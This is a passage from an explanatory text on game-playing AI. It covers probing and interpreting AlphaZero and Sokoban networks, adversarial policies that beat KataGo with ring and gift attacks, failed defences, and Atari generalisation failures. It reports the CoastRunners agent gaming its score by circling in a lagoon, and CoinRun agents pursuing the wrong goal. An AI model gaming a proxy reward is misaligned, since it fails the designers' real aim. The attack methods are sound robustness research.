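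A network that started with random weights would fail such a test, because it would use up its actions long before it had learned enough to play well. But the score counts only actions in the new game, not what the model learned before it. Developers of the leading models rarely publish how much data they train on. Meta's Llama 3, an older model from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 250,000 years to read that much.

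## What can be read from a trained network

### Checking a strategy and understanding it

A strategy can be readable in two senses. It is checkable if a person can look up its move in any state and compare it with the right one. It is understandable if a person can see why it makes that move, well enough to predict its moves in other states.

A programmer can check each entry in a table and correct it without changing the rest, because each entry belongs to one state. But a large table contains no explanation of its entries. The seven-piece chess tables contain the forced win that takes 1,034 moves, and grandmasters can't explain most of its moves. The castle guard's state machine has three states and a handful of rules, so a reader can both check and understand it. The rules show that the guard retreats when his health is low, and why.

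A trained neural network can't be read or corrected one situation at a time, at least without further work. OpenAI's developers can print all 159 million parameters of OpenAI Five, but no parameter belongs to any one situation in the game. They can run the network on a situation and see which action it gives the highest probability, but they learn little about the next situation this way, and they can't correct the action without changing parameters that are also used in other situations. Researchers therefore either study the numbers inside the network or build a smaller, readable program that plays like it.

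### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something about the game from a network's activations, the outputs of its units. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether the king is in check, that layer contains this information in an easily accessible form.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had never seen a human game. They defined each concept as a short program that computes a number from a position. Some came from the hand-written scoring formula of an older version of Stockfish, such as its scores for king safety and for mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player can capture the enemy queen. For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe of the form

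g = w·z + b

Here z is the list of the layer's 16,384 activations. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in the list w, sums the results and adds a constant b. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the network. A penalty pushes most of the weights in w to 0, so the probe relies on few units. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept from the locations of the pieces instead of reading it from the activations.

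They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, they measured success by r², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 4 and the probe gives a squared error of 1, r² is 0.75. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of concepts.

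Many concepts were much easier to predict from the trained network than from the raw board. The preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reports an r² above 0.75 for predicting Stockfish's total score after ten of the network's 20 layers. Many concepts were hard to read for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then quickly became readable. McGrath and colleagues also used differences in piece counts to predict the network's value output. After 128,000 steps, the best weights for this prediction were close to the piece values that beginners learn. King safety and mobility became important later than piece count.

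Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions before seeing the other results, by comparing games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought that the improvement between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps was mainly in evaluating what pieces are worth, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

In 12 of the probe's largest errors, it rated the position much better for White than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture, because Stockfish's search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network benefits from looking at least one move ahead. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move.

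Some concepts were hard to read from any layer, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may still represent them by spreading the information over many units or combining those units in a way that a simple probe can't detect. Threats could be read from the early layers but much less well from the later ones, perhaps because the network had already used the information.

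A finding about one trained network may not hold for another. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the training, concepts developed in much the same way, but preferences for particular moves differed. In a common opening, two of four networks gave one of Black's replies a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply a probability between 85% and 90%. Many experts consider the two replies equally good.

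### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the concept when it chooses a move. The probe may also have found something else that usually occurs with the concept. For example, kings tend to be safer when few pieces are left, so a probe for king safety could partly succeed by detecting the number of pieces.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether chess networks use the board that a probe can read from them. They trained 24 networks, without reinforcement learning, to predict the next move from the earlier moves. Half of the networks were also trained to predict the current board. Probes could read the board from the last layer. If the networks relied on this information, moves that confused the probe should also have led them to play illegal moves. But for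 all 12 networks trained on random games, an opponent that tried to confuse the probe provoked an illegal move in fewer games than one that moved at random.

When this opponent provoked an illegal move from networks trained on the largest sets of games, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in 81% to 98% of cases. In these cases, the last layer therefore contained the information that ruled the move out, but the network still played it. The networks might still use the board in earlier layers, which these probes did not examine. Balogh and Jelasity also cite studies of Othello that found a causal link between the board a probe reads and the moves a network predicts.

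### Changing activations to test their effect

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing the activations that seem to carry it and seeing whether the move changes. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero and chess puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions per theme. They found a list of weights for each theme, much like a probe's, and added a small multiple of it to the network's activations. This could raise the share of that theme's puzzles that the network solved without search. The improvement was largest for the weights that had best predicted the theme in new positions, so the network does use at least some of the information they capture.

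In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) used a more precise test on Leela Chess Zero's network, again without search. They chose puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly so that the winning combination fails. They ran the network on the original position but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. If the network needs the information stored at that square, the correct move should become less likely.

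Replacing the activations for most squares had little effect, but one of the most important squares was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the player's move after the reply with 92% accuracy. These results apply to positions where the network finds a single best line, and they don't show that it compares many lines as a tree search does.

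Researchers have learned more about planning from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that processes each position several times before it acts. For every square, their probes predicted whether the player would later step there or push a box from there, and in which direction. Together, these predictions form a map of the intended route, and the map changes as the network keeps processing the position. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different route, the network often followed it.

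Taufeeque and colleagues reached a similar result in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (2024) with a network of 1.29 million parameters. Their program sometimes walked in circles before a difficult stretch, which gave it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes part of the mechanism. Groups of units represent moves in particular directions, and the network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares until they meet. When routes compete, the one with the strongest activations suppresses the others.

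This is among the most complete accounts of how a game-playing network chooses its actions, but it is still partial. The network is also unusually easy to study, because it has less than a hundredth of OpenAI Five's parameters and researchers can draw a Sokoban plan as a route on the board.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that seem to matter most to a network's decision. One way to make a map is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this for every patch. People can easily read too much into the result.

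Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested some of these interpretations on programs that play Atari games. In *Breakout*, maps often highlight the tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggests that the program has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel, but it largely disappeared when the researchers moved the tunnel to other parts of the wall. In *Amidar*, the maps highlighted the score display. Changing the displayed score did affect play, but the strength of the highlighting poorly predicted the size of the effect.

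A saliency map shows where changing the input affects the output in one situation. It doesn't show what the network has recognised there, and one map can't establish that the network "is aiming for the tunnel", because that claim covers many other situations. McGrath and colleagues also cite work on image networks in which explanations from a trained network looked just like those from an untrained one. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but that researchers need experiments to test them.

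### Turning a network into a state machine

Instead of explaining a network, researchers can try to replace it with something simpler. Koul, Greydanus and Fern (2019), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted Atari policies into state machines. Their networks had a memory much like the LSTM in OpenAI Five. The conversion works as follows:

1. A small additional network compresses the memory into a short code in which every number is −1, 0 or 1. Another does the same for the features that the policy network extracts from the screen.
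2. The researchers train these additions so that the policy can continue to play from the codes.
3. The program plays many games and records which memory code follows each combination of memory code and screen code.
4. A standard algorithm merges memory codes that always lead to the same behaviour.

The remaining memory codes are the states of the machine. A code of 64 three-valued numbers can take 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, values, but a program that plays one game in one style needs very few of them. For *Pong*, the final machine had 3 states and distinguished 10 kinds of screen, and it still played perfectly. For *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the machine put every screen in the same category, so the policy was ignoring the traffic. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the converted policies scored lower than the original networks.

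Even the *Pong* machine is only partly readable. A person can follow its three states on paper, but a neural network still sorts each new screen into one of the ten kinds. To understand the machine, someone has to look at many screens of each kind and guess what they have in common.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above the bat. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that trains such a tree to imitate a network.

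Training the tree only on moves from the network's own games works badly, because the tree's small mistakes lead to states that the network never reached and for which the tree has no examples. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the move the network would choose in each state the tree reaches, adds these states and moves to the examples and trains a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

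VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake matters more, so the tree can use its limited number of questions on those states. The weight is the difference between the network's Q values for the best and worst actions. In a simplified *Pong* where a point is worth 1, this difference is close to 0 when the ball is on the far side, because the player still has time to correct any move. Just before the ball arrives, the right move may be worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so the weight is 2.

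For *Pong*, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. If every question has two answers, 384 of the nodes are questions and 385 are actions. A person can check any one decision by following a short series of questions, though few people could keep the whole tree in mind. Smaller trees of this kind are also suitable for formal proofs. But the questions are about quantities such as the position and speed of the ball and bat, which another program has to supply because the tree doesn't receive the screen.

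### Why this works for Pong but not for Go

In *Pong*, a few numbers determine the best action, and a small change in them rarely alters it. The possible states therefore fall into a few large regions, each with its own best action, and a decision tree needs only enough tests to separate those regions.

In Go, the right move can depend on a single stone far away. A decision tree that had to treat every arrangement of just 20 points differently would need 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, leaves, and the board has 361 points. A tree that tests individual points also needs separate branches to recognize the same surrounded group in each part of the board, while a convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere.

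A simple strategy can require an enormous decision tree. The winning rule for Nim takes only a few lines, but it depends on whether each column has an odd or even number of 1s when the heap sizes are written in binary. With 100 heaps, a tree that tested one digit at a time would need 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, leaves for a single column, because changing any digit changes the result. The rule is short only when it is written with a suitable operation, such as exclusive or. Researchers might likewise shorten a tree for Go by including tests for whether a ladder works or a group is safe. But another program would have to carry out these tests, often by searching ahead, and nobody has found a set of them that is sufficient for expert play.

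An approximate tree wouldn't solve the problem. If it agreed with a strong network on 95% of moves, it would still choose differently about four times in a game with 75 moves per player, and one bad move can lose a large group. It also wouldn't explain the network's moves where the two disagree, which may include the ones people most want to understand.

### Explaining a single move

Probes and interventions have shown that some networks contain particular information and that some of it affects their moves, but they are far from fully explaining why a program chose one move over another. McGrath and colleagues found that most of the human concepts they tested became readable in the first half of AlphaZero's network and did not become more readable after that. They also looked for patterns in the activations without starting from human concepts. Most of the patterns they found in the later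 layers, which are closer to the choice of move, remain unexplained.

A complete account must also include the search. The search tree is a table, so a programmer can check it. The tree might show that the program rejected a capture because of a reply five turns later. But the network assigned the value of the position after that reply, and its reasons for that value are unknown. Studying the network alone can miss even more, because the search can supply good moves that the network hasn't learned, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with tactical hints.

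### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn from a network without fully explaining it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't, and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned only recently. In each position, the paper compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. The paper then looked for a short list of weights that gave higher scores to the activations along the chosen line than to those along the rejected lines. Each list was a candidate concept, and other positions where it also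 separated good lines from bad ones were used as examples of the concept.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of a concept's examples and checked whether it then played better on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of those left because activations from human games could account for them as well as activations from AlphaZero's games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

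Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Afterwards they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

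| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still have the better position. Without that advance, the sacrifice would lose. Players already knew how to provoke weaknesses, but here the provocation prepared an unusual long-term sacrifice.

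The results are encouraging but don't establish that the grandmasters learned these concepts. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. No control group studied other AlphaZero games before the second set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have started looking for stranger moves, although they think this less likely with such experienced players. The researchers also struggle to put the concepts into words, so the grandmasters may have learned to recognise something nobody can yet explain.

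### What Go players learn from programs

Professional Go players have run a much larger version of this experiment since strong programs became available. They try a move in a program such as KataGo, look at the estimated chance of winning and the expected replies, and work out their own reasons for the result without examining activations.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that link Go programs to players making better and more original moves, but also settling on fewer patterns. The paper covers professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measures "tension", or how strongly unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. The researchers had KataGo predict who would own each point, added a stone at a random place and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many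 times and combined the links into one number for each position.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then remained above its old level. Modern professionals leave more of the board unsettled than earlier ones did, which brings them closer to strong programs. They also play slightly closer to the previous move and touch enemy stones more often, but these changes don't account for the rise in tension, so they don't seem to be just copying simple habits.

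The programs are probably only part of the cause. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals. Higher tension doesn't by itself mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random games have even more. Cerioli and colleagues distinguish professionals' games from these by how far apart successive moves are and how many stones the players capture. They also found that in close games, professionals make more mistakes as the middle game goes on, while the programs they tested continue to make few. Professionals seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions, but they still handle them less well than the programs do.

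## Where strong game agents fail

### Average results and rare positions

A neural network gives an output for every possible position, but training corrects that output only in positions that the training games reach. Everywhere else, the output depends on how the shared weights generalise. In Fern's grid, for example, an update that improved the estimate for a neighbouring square made the far corner's estimate much too high.

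A program's average results are a poor measure of rare errors that an opponent can exploit. Suppose a Go program misjudges one type of position so badly that it always loses from there, and this type comes up in one ordinary game in a million. Correcting the error would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points, too little to detect in any match. But an opponent who can bring about such a position in every game will win every game.

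Self-play can leave an error like this in place for a long time. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe, neither side is likely to attack one, and the games that would expose the error hardly ever occur. One way to look for such errors is to train an adversarial policy, a strategy whose only purpose is to make one particular opponent play badly.

### An attack on KataGo

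Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone who downloads the program can, but it had no access to the weights.

The attacker learns much as KataGo does, by combining a network with tree search, but Wang and colleagues changed the training in several ways:

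- The attacker plays against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trains only on its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
- When its search reaches one of KataGo's turns, it uses KataGo's network to predict the reply. An ordinary search would assume that KataGo plays like the attacker.
- It starts with random weights against an early, weak version of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and eventually to versions that search before each move.

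The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost, so the trick depends heavily on the scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

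A new attacker trained against KataGo with this rule in place found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones join up into a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it until one more stone captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when the ring is already lost.

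This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. The attacker used only 600 simulations per move. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, so more training doesn't explain its wins. It was also a very poor Go player. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats the best humans, but human amateurs beat the attacker, so these players can't be ranked consistently by ordinary playing strength.

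Researchers calculated exploitability for limit hold'em, but nobody can do so for a Go program. An attacker's win rate gives a lower bound, and for KataGo that bound is close to the worst possible result. Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained a similar attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. It won 90% of games against the network alone and 65% when the copy ran 800 simulations per move.

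### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the ring attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. These rates are low, but the attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its opponent's. The attacker also loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win no games against such programs.

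People transferred the attack much more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the same idea without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt in the same way.

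Human attackers can adapt their plan to KataGo's replies and still win, so the program must be misjudging a whole class of positions rather than just replying badly to one memorised sequence of moves. Wang and colleagues found a trace of this inside KataGo's network when they compared a position that contained a ring with one in which a single different stone broke it. A few groups of units in one layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference.

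David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network evaluates a group's safety by a local procedure that works on ordinary groups but not on ring-shaped ones. Such a procedure could, for example, pass information from stone to stone and count the same empty points again after going round the ring. Wu had seen other networks evaluate such groups wrongly some years earlier. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the weakness to win games, although many professionals and amateurs had played KataGo since 2019.

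### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the ring attack and found a way to beat each one. The problem has been hard to fix even though a beginner can learn to watch for the attack in a few minutes and developers can generate as many examples of it as they like.

Wu had already introduced one of these defences in December 2022, when he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker gradually stopped winning, but when Tseng and colleagues retrained it against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% back to 92%. The retraining took 8% as much computation as the defence, and the attacker still built rings, in a slightly different form.

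KataGo also loses to the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and KataGo loses a much larger area as a result. One of the network's inputs marks moves that are illegal for this reason, so the network receives the information needed to avoid the mistake.

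For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play, to preserve its ability to play normally. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo won nearly all its games against the attackers it had already faced. But a new attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against the final one at 512 simulations per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

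The web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how this attacker builds its ring. The attacker first leads KataGo to place pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them, a formation that is often strong in normal play because the pairs are hard to separate. In one game, the first such formation appears at move 24, and by move 102 the formations are part of a large ring.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, whose filters each cover a small area of the board, with a transformer, whose layers can each relate any point directly to any other. This might avoid the weakness if it came from combining information locally. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations per move. It won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring attacker then won 78% of its games against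 the transformer, even when the transformer ran 65,536 simulations per move. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 simulations. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but these results give no reason to expect that switching to one will remove the weakness by itself.

The table shows how often attackers won at different amounts of search. The figures for the December 2023 version with rings come from *Beyond the Board*, another account of the project.

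| Defending program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| | | 1 million | 82% |
| | | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
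| | | 4,096 | 4% |
| | Ring, final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps, but it's slow and doesn't fully protect KataGo. KataGo's search scores new positions with the same network that misjudges rings, so the error remains until the search follows a line of play almost to the capture. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and the undefended KataGo still lost most of its games at that setting. After the nine rounds of training, a modest increase in search stopped one attacker but not the other.

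The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues also found that stopping any one known attacker took little computation. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so a faster way to produce varied attacks might make this defence much stronger. But the networks failed to generalise from one ring to another. The later attacks differ in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender.

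Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since a program whose opponent always shares its blind spots is unlikely to explore them. But all the programs they tested learned by self-play with deep networks, so the experiments can't separate the effect of self-play from that of deep learning in general. Training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might work better.

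### Easier Atari games, lower scores

An agent can also fail when no opponent is looking for its weaknesses. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took agents trained on 200 million frames of an ordinary Atari game and tested them on slightly altered versions, made by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Most changes made the game easier or affected only its appearance. The table shows some typical scores before and after a change. IMPALA is a policy method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, and the IMPALA agents here had a larger network than the DQN agents.

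| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*: the opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| *Breakout*: the bat and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Boxing*: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Frostbite*: the ice floes don't move | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| *Kangaroo*: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
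| *Space Invaders*: the shields are three pixels further right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

About 130 people took a similar test, each with one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games but fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the altered version added police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it had a different maze.

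The result in *Pong* occurs because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with its bat, so the bat's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Suppose a program estimates the ball's height as w₁ × (ball's height) + w₂ × (opponent's height). If the two heights always match in training, any weights that add up to 1 give the right answer. When both weights start at 0, each gradient step changes them equally, so they end up at 0.5 each. If the opponent then stays at height 0 while the ball flies to height 10, the program estimates 5 and moves its bat to the wrong place.

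Researchers call this shortcut learning, where the agent relies on a cue that works in training but has no necessary connection to the task. In *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), PPO agents trained on normal *Pong* scored 16 in that game but −12.6 against the opponent that stands still. Agents trained against that opponent scored 18.1, so the network could learn the altered game. A saliency map wouldn't have revealed the shortcut, because it highlights the ball and both bats without showing how the agent uses them.

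The comparison with people has weaknesses. The human players could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. People also always played the altered version last, when they had the most practice. An agent's score can fall a long way and still be no worse than a beginner's. In a much smaller test by Delfosse and colleagues, people scored −13.7 in normal *Pong* and −12.2 in the altered game, about the same as the PPO agents after their scores collapsed.

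Some of the failures have causes other than shortcuts. In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and can earn points by punching monkeys. In a version without monkeys, the climb is safe, but an agent that has learned to collect points by fighting loses its main source of reward. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO agents scored 0 in this version even when they trained on it from the start. Random exploration apparently never led them to the remaining rewards, as with DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

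The agents did well on some tests. When the flying enemies in *Star Gunner* stood still, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000, and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000. IMPALA's average over all the altered games stayed above the human level, although its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Agents given a list of objects instead of a screen could ignore colour changes, but their scores still fell sharply in most games where the change affected how the game worked. Among these agents, those that used decision trees coped best and lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games.

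### Wrong scores and wrong goals

An agent can also score well while failing at the task its designers intended. OpenAI reported the best-known case in 2016, from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The goal is to finish the race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

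The learning method worked as intended in *CoastRunners*. The problem was the score, which the designers had used as a substitute for winning the race. More training or a better algorithm would only have made the agent better at circling. The solution is to reward something closer to the real aim, such as progress along the course. Similarly, Delfosse and colleagues suggest giving *Kangaroo* agents less reward for punching monkeys and more for reaching the joey.

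In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the score is right, but the agent learns to pursue something else that coincided with it in training. Delfosse and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues with *CoinRun*, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same rewards, and the agents learned to run to the end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and kept running.

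The varied obstacles and backgrounds in *CoinRun*'s randomly generated training levels didn't help the agents, because the position of the coin, the one feature that mattered, never varied. Changing the reward wouldn't have helped either, since it was already correct. The agents needed levels in which the coin and the end of the level were in different places.

The two faults can look alike to someone watching the agent, but circling in the lagoon earns a high score and running past the coin doesn't. Delfosse and colleagues also count the *Pong* shortcut as goal misgeneralisation, but the *Pong* agents can no longer hit the ball, whereas the *CoinRun* agents still run and jump skilfully, only to the wrong place. KataGo's losses to the ring attack are also failures of skill. It is correctly rewarded for winning and still searches for winning moves, but it wrongly evaluates which positions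 are winning.

### Results in ordinary play

These programs are still strong against ordinary opponents. A few days after beating the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, OpenAI Five played against the public for four days. Berner and colleagues report that it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games and lost 42, to 29 different teams. This is strong evidence that OpenAI Five could handle the strategies that thousands of players normally use. It is much weaker evidence that it could withstand an attacker who had months to practice against a fixed copy, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did against KataGo.

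In July 2026, KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player. Shin had a two-stone handicap, so he began with two extra stones on the board. He lost the first game but won the next two. The Korea Times (2026) puts his advantage at the start of the third game at 18.5 points and his estimated chance of winning at 99%.

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. If the estimate of his starting advantage is right, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, so it outplayed him in both, but not by enough to make up for the handicap. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

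The result was still a surprise, since some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. It suggests that KataGo's play against humans is some way from the best possible. Even a perfect player could lose from 18 points behind if the opponent made few mistakes, so the losses alone don't prove that KataGo made any. But a player who is behind can set traps that only a perfect opponent would be sure to avoid, and Shin noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks of this kind. This is probably because its search assumes an opponent who replies as well as KataGo would, and against such an opponent a trap only loses more points.

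KataGo also lost an important fight in the second game. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but with his 102nd move he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. KataGo's calculations gave the cut a lower chance of success than a quieter move, but the fight that followed secured Shin's lead.

These are the shortcomings of a very strong player, unlike the defect behind the ring attack. Shin studied KataGo for months and played some of the best Go that any human can, and he still needed a head start to win. The ring attacker starts level and plays so badly that amateurs beat it, and the researcher who copied its method won even after giving the program nine stones. The analysis of Shin's third game showed KataGo losing throughout, with Shin's estimated chance of winning never below 95%. In the ring games, KataGo's estimate often showed an almost certain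 win for KataGo until one move before the capture.

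## What can be proved, tested or only assumed

A game program can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate, so anyone relying on it needs evidence other than its own estimates. The strongest evidence is a proof that holds against every possible opponent, and the weakest is a record of wins against particular opponents.

### Proofs that cover all play

A solved game offers the strongest assurance, but only a strong solution covers every position that can arise. Othello's solution is weak, so it may not give the best move for a position taken from the middle of a game.

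A proof also holds only for the goal it assumes. Takizawa notes that playing Othello to win and playing it for the largest margin are different games, and their best moves may differ. He also distinguishes a stored solution, which a program can use to look up moves, from a certificate, which lets other people check the solution. Without a certificate, users have to assume that the solver had no bugs.

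In limit hold'em, the calculated exploitability of Cepheus gives a similar assurance that no opponent can win more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average. Nobody has a comparable assurance for a deep network that plays full-board Go, chess or Dota 2.

### Proofs for part of a game

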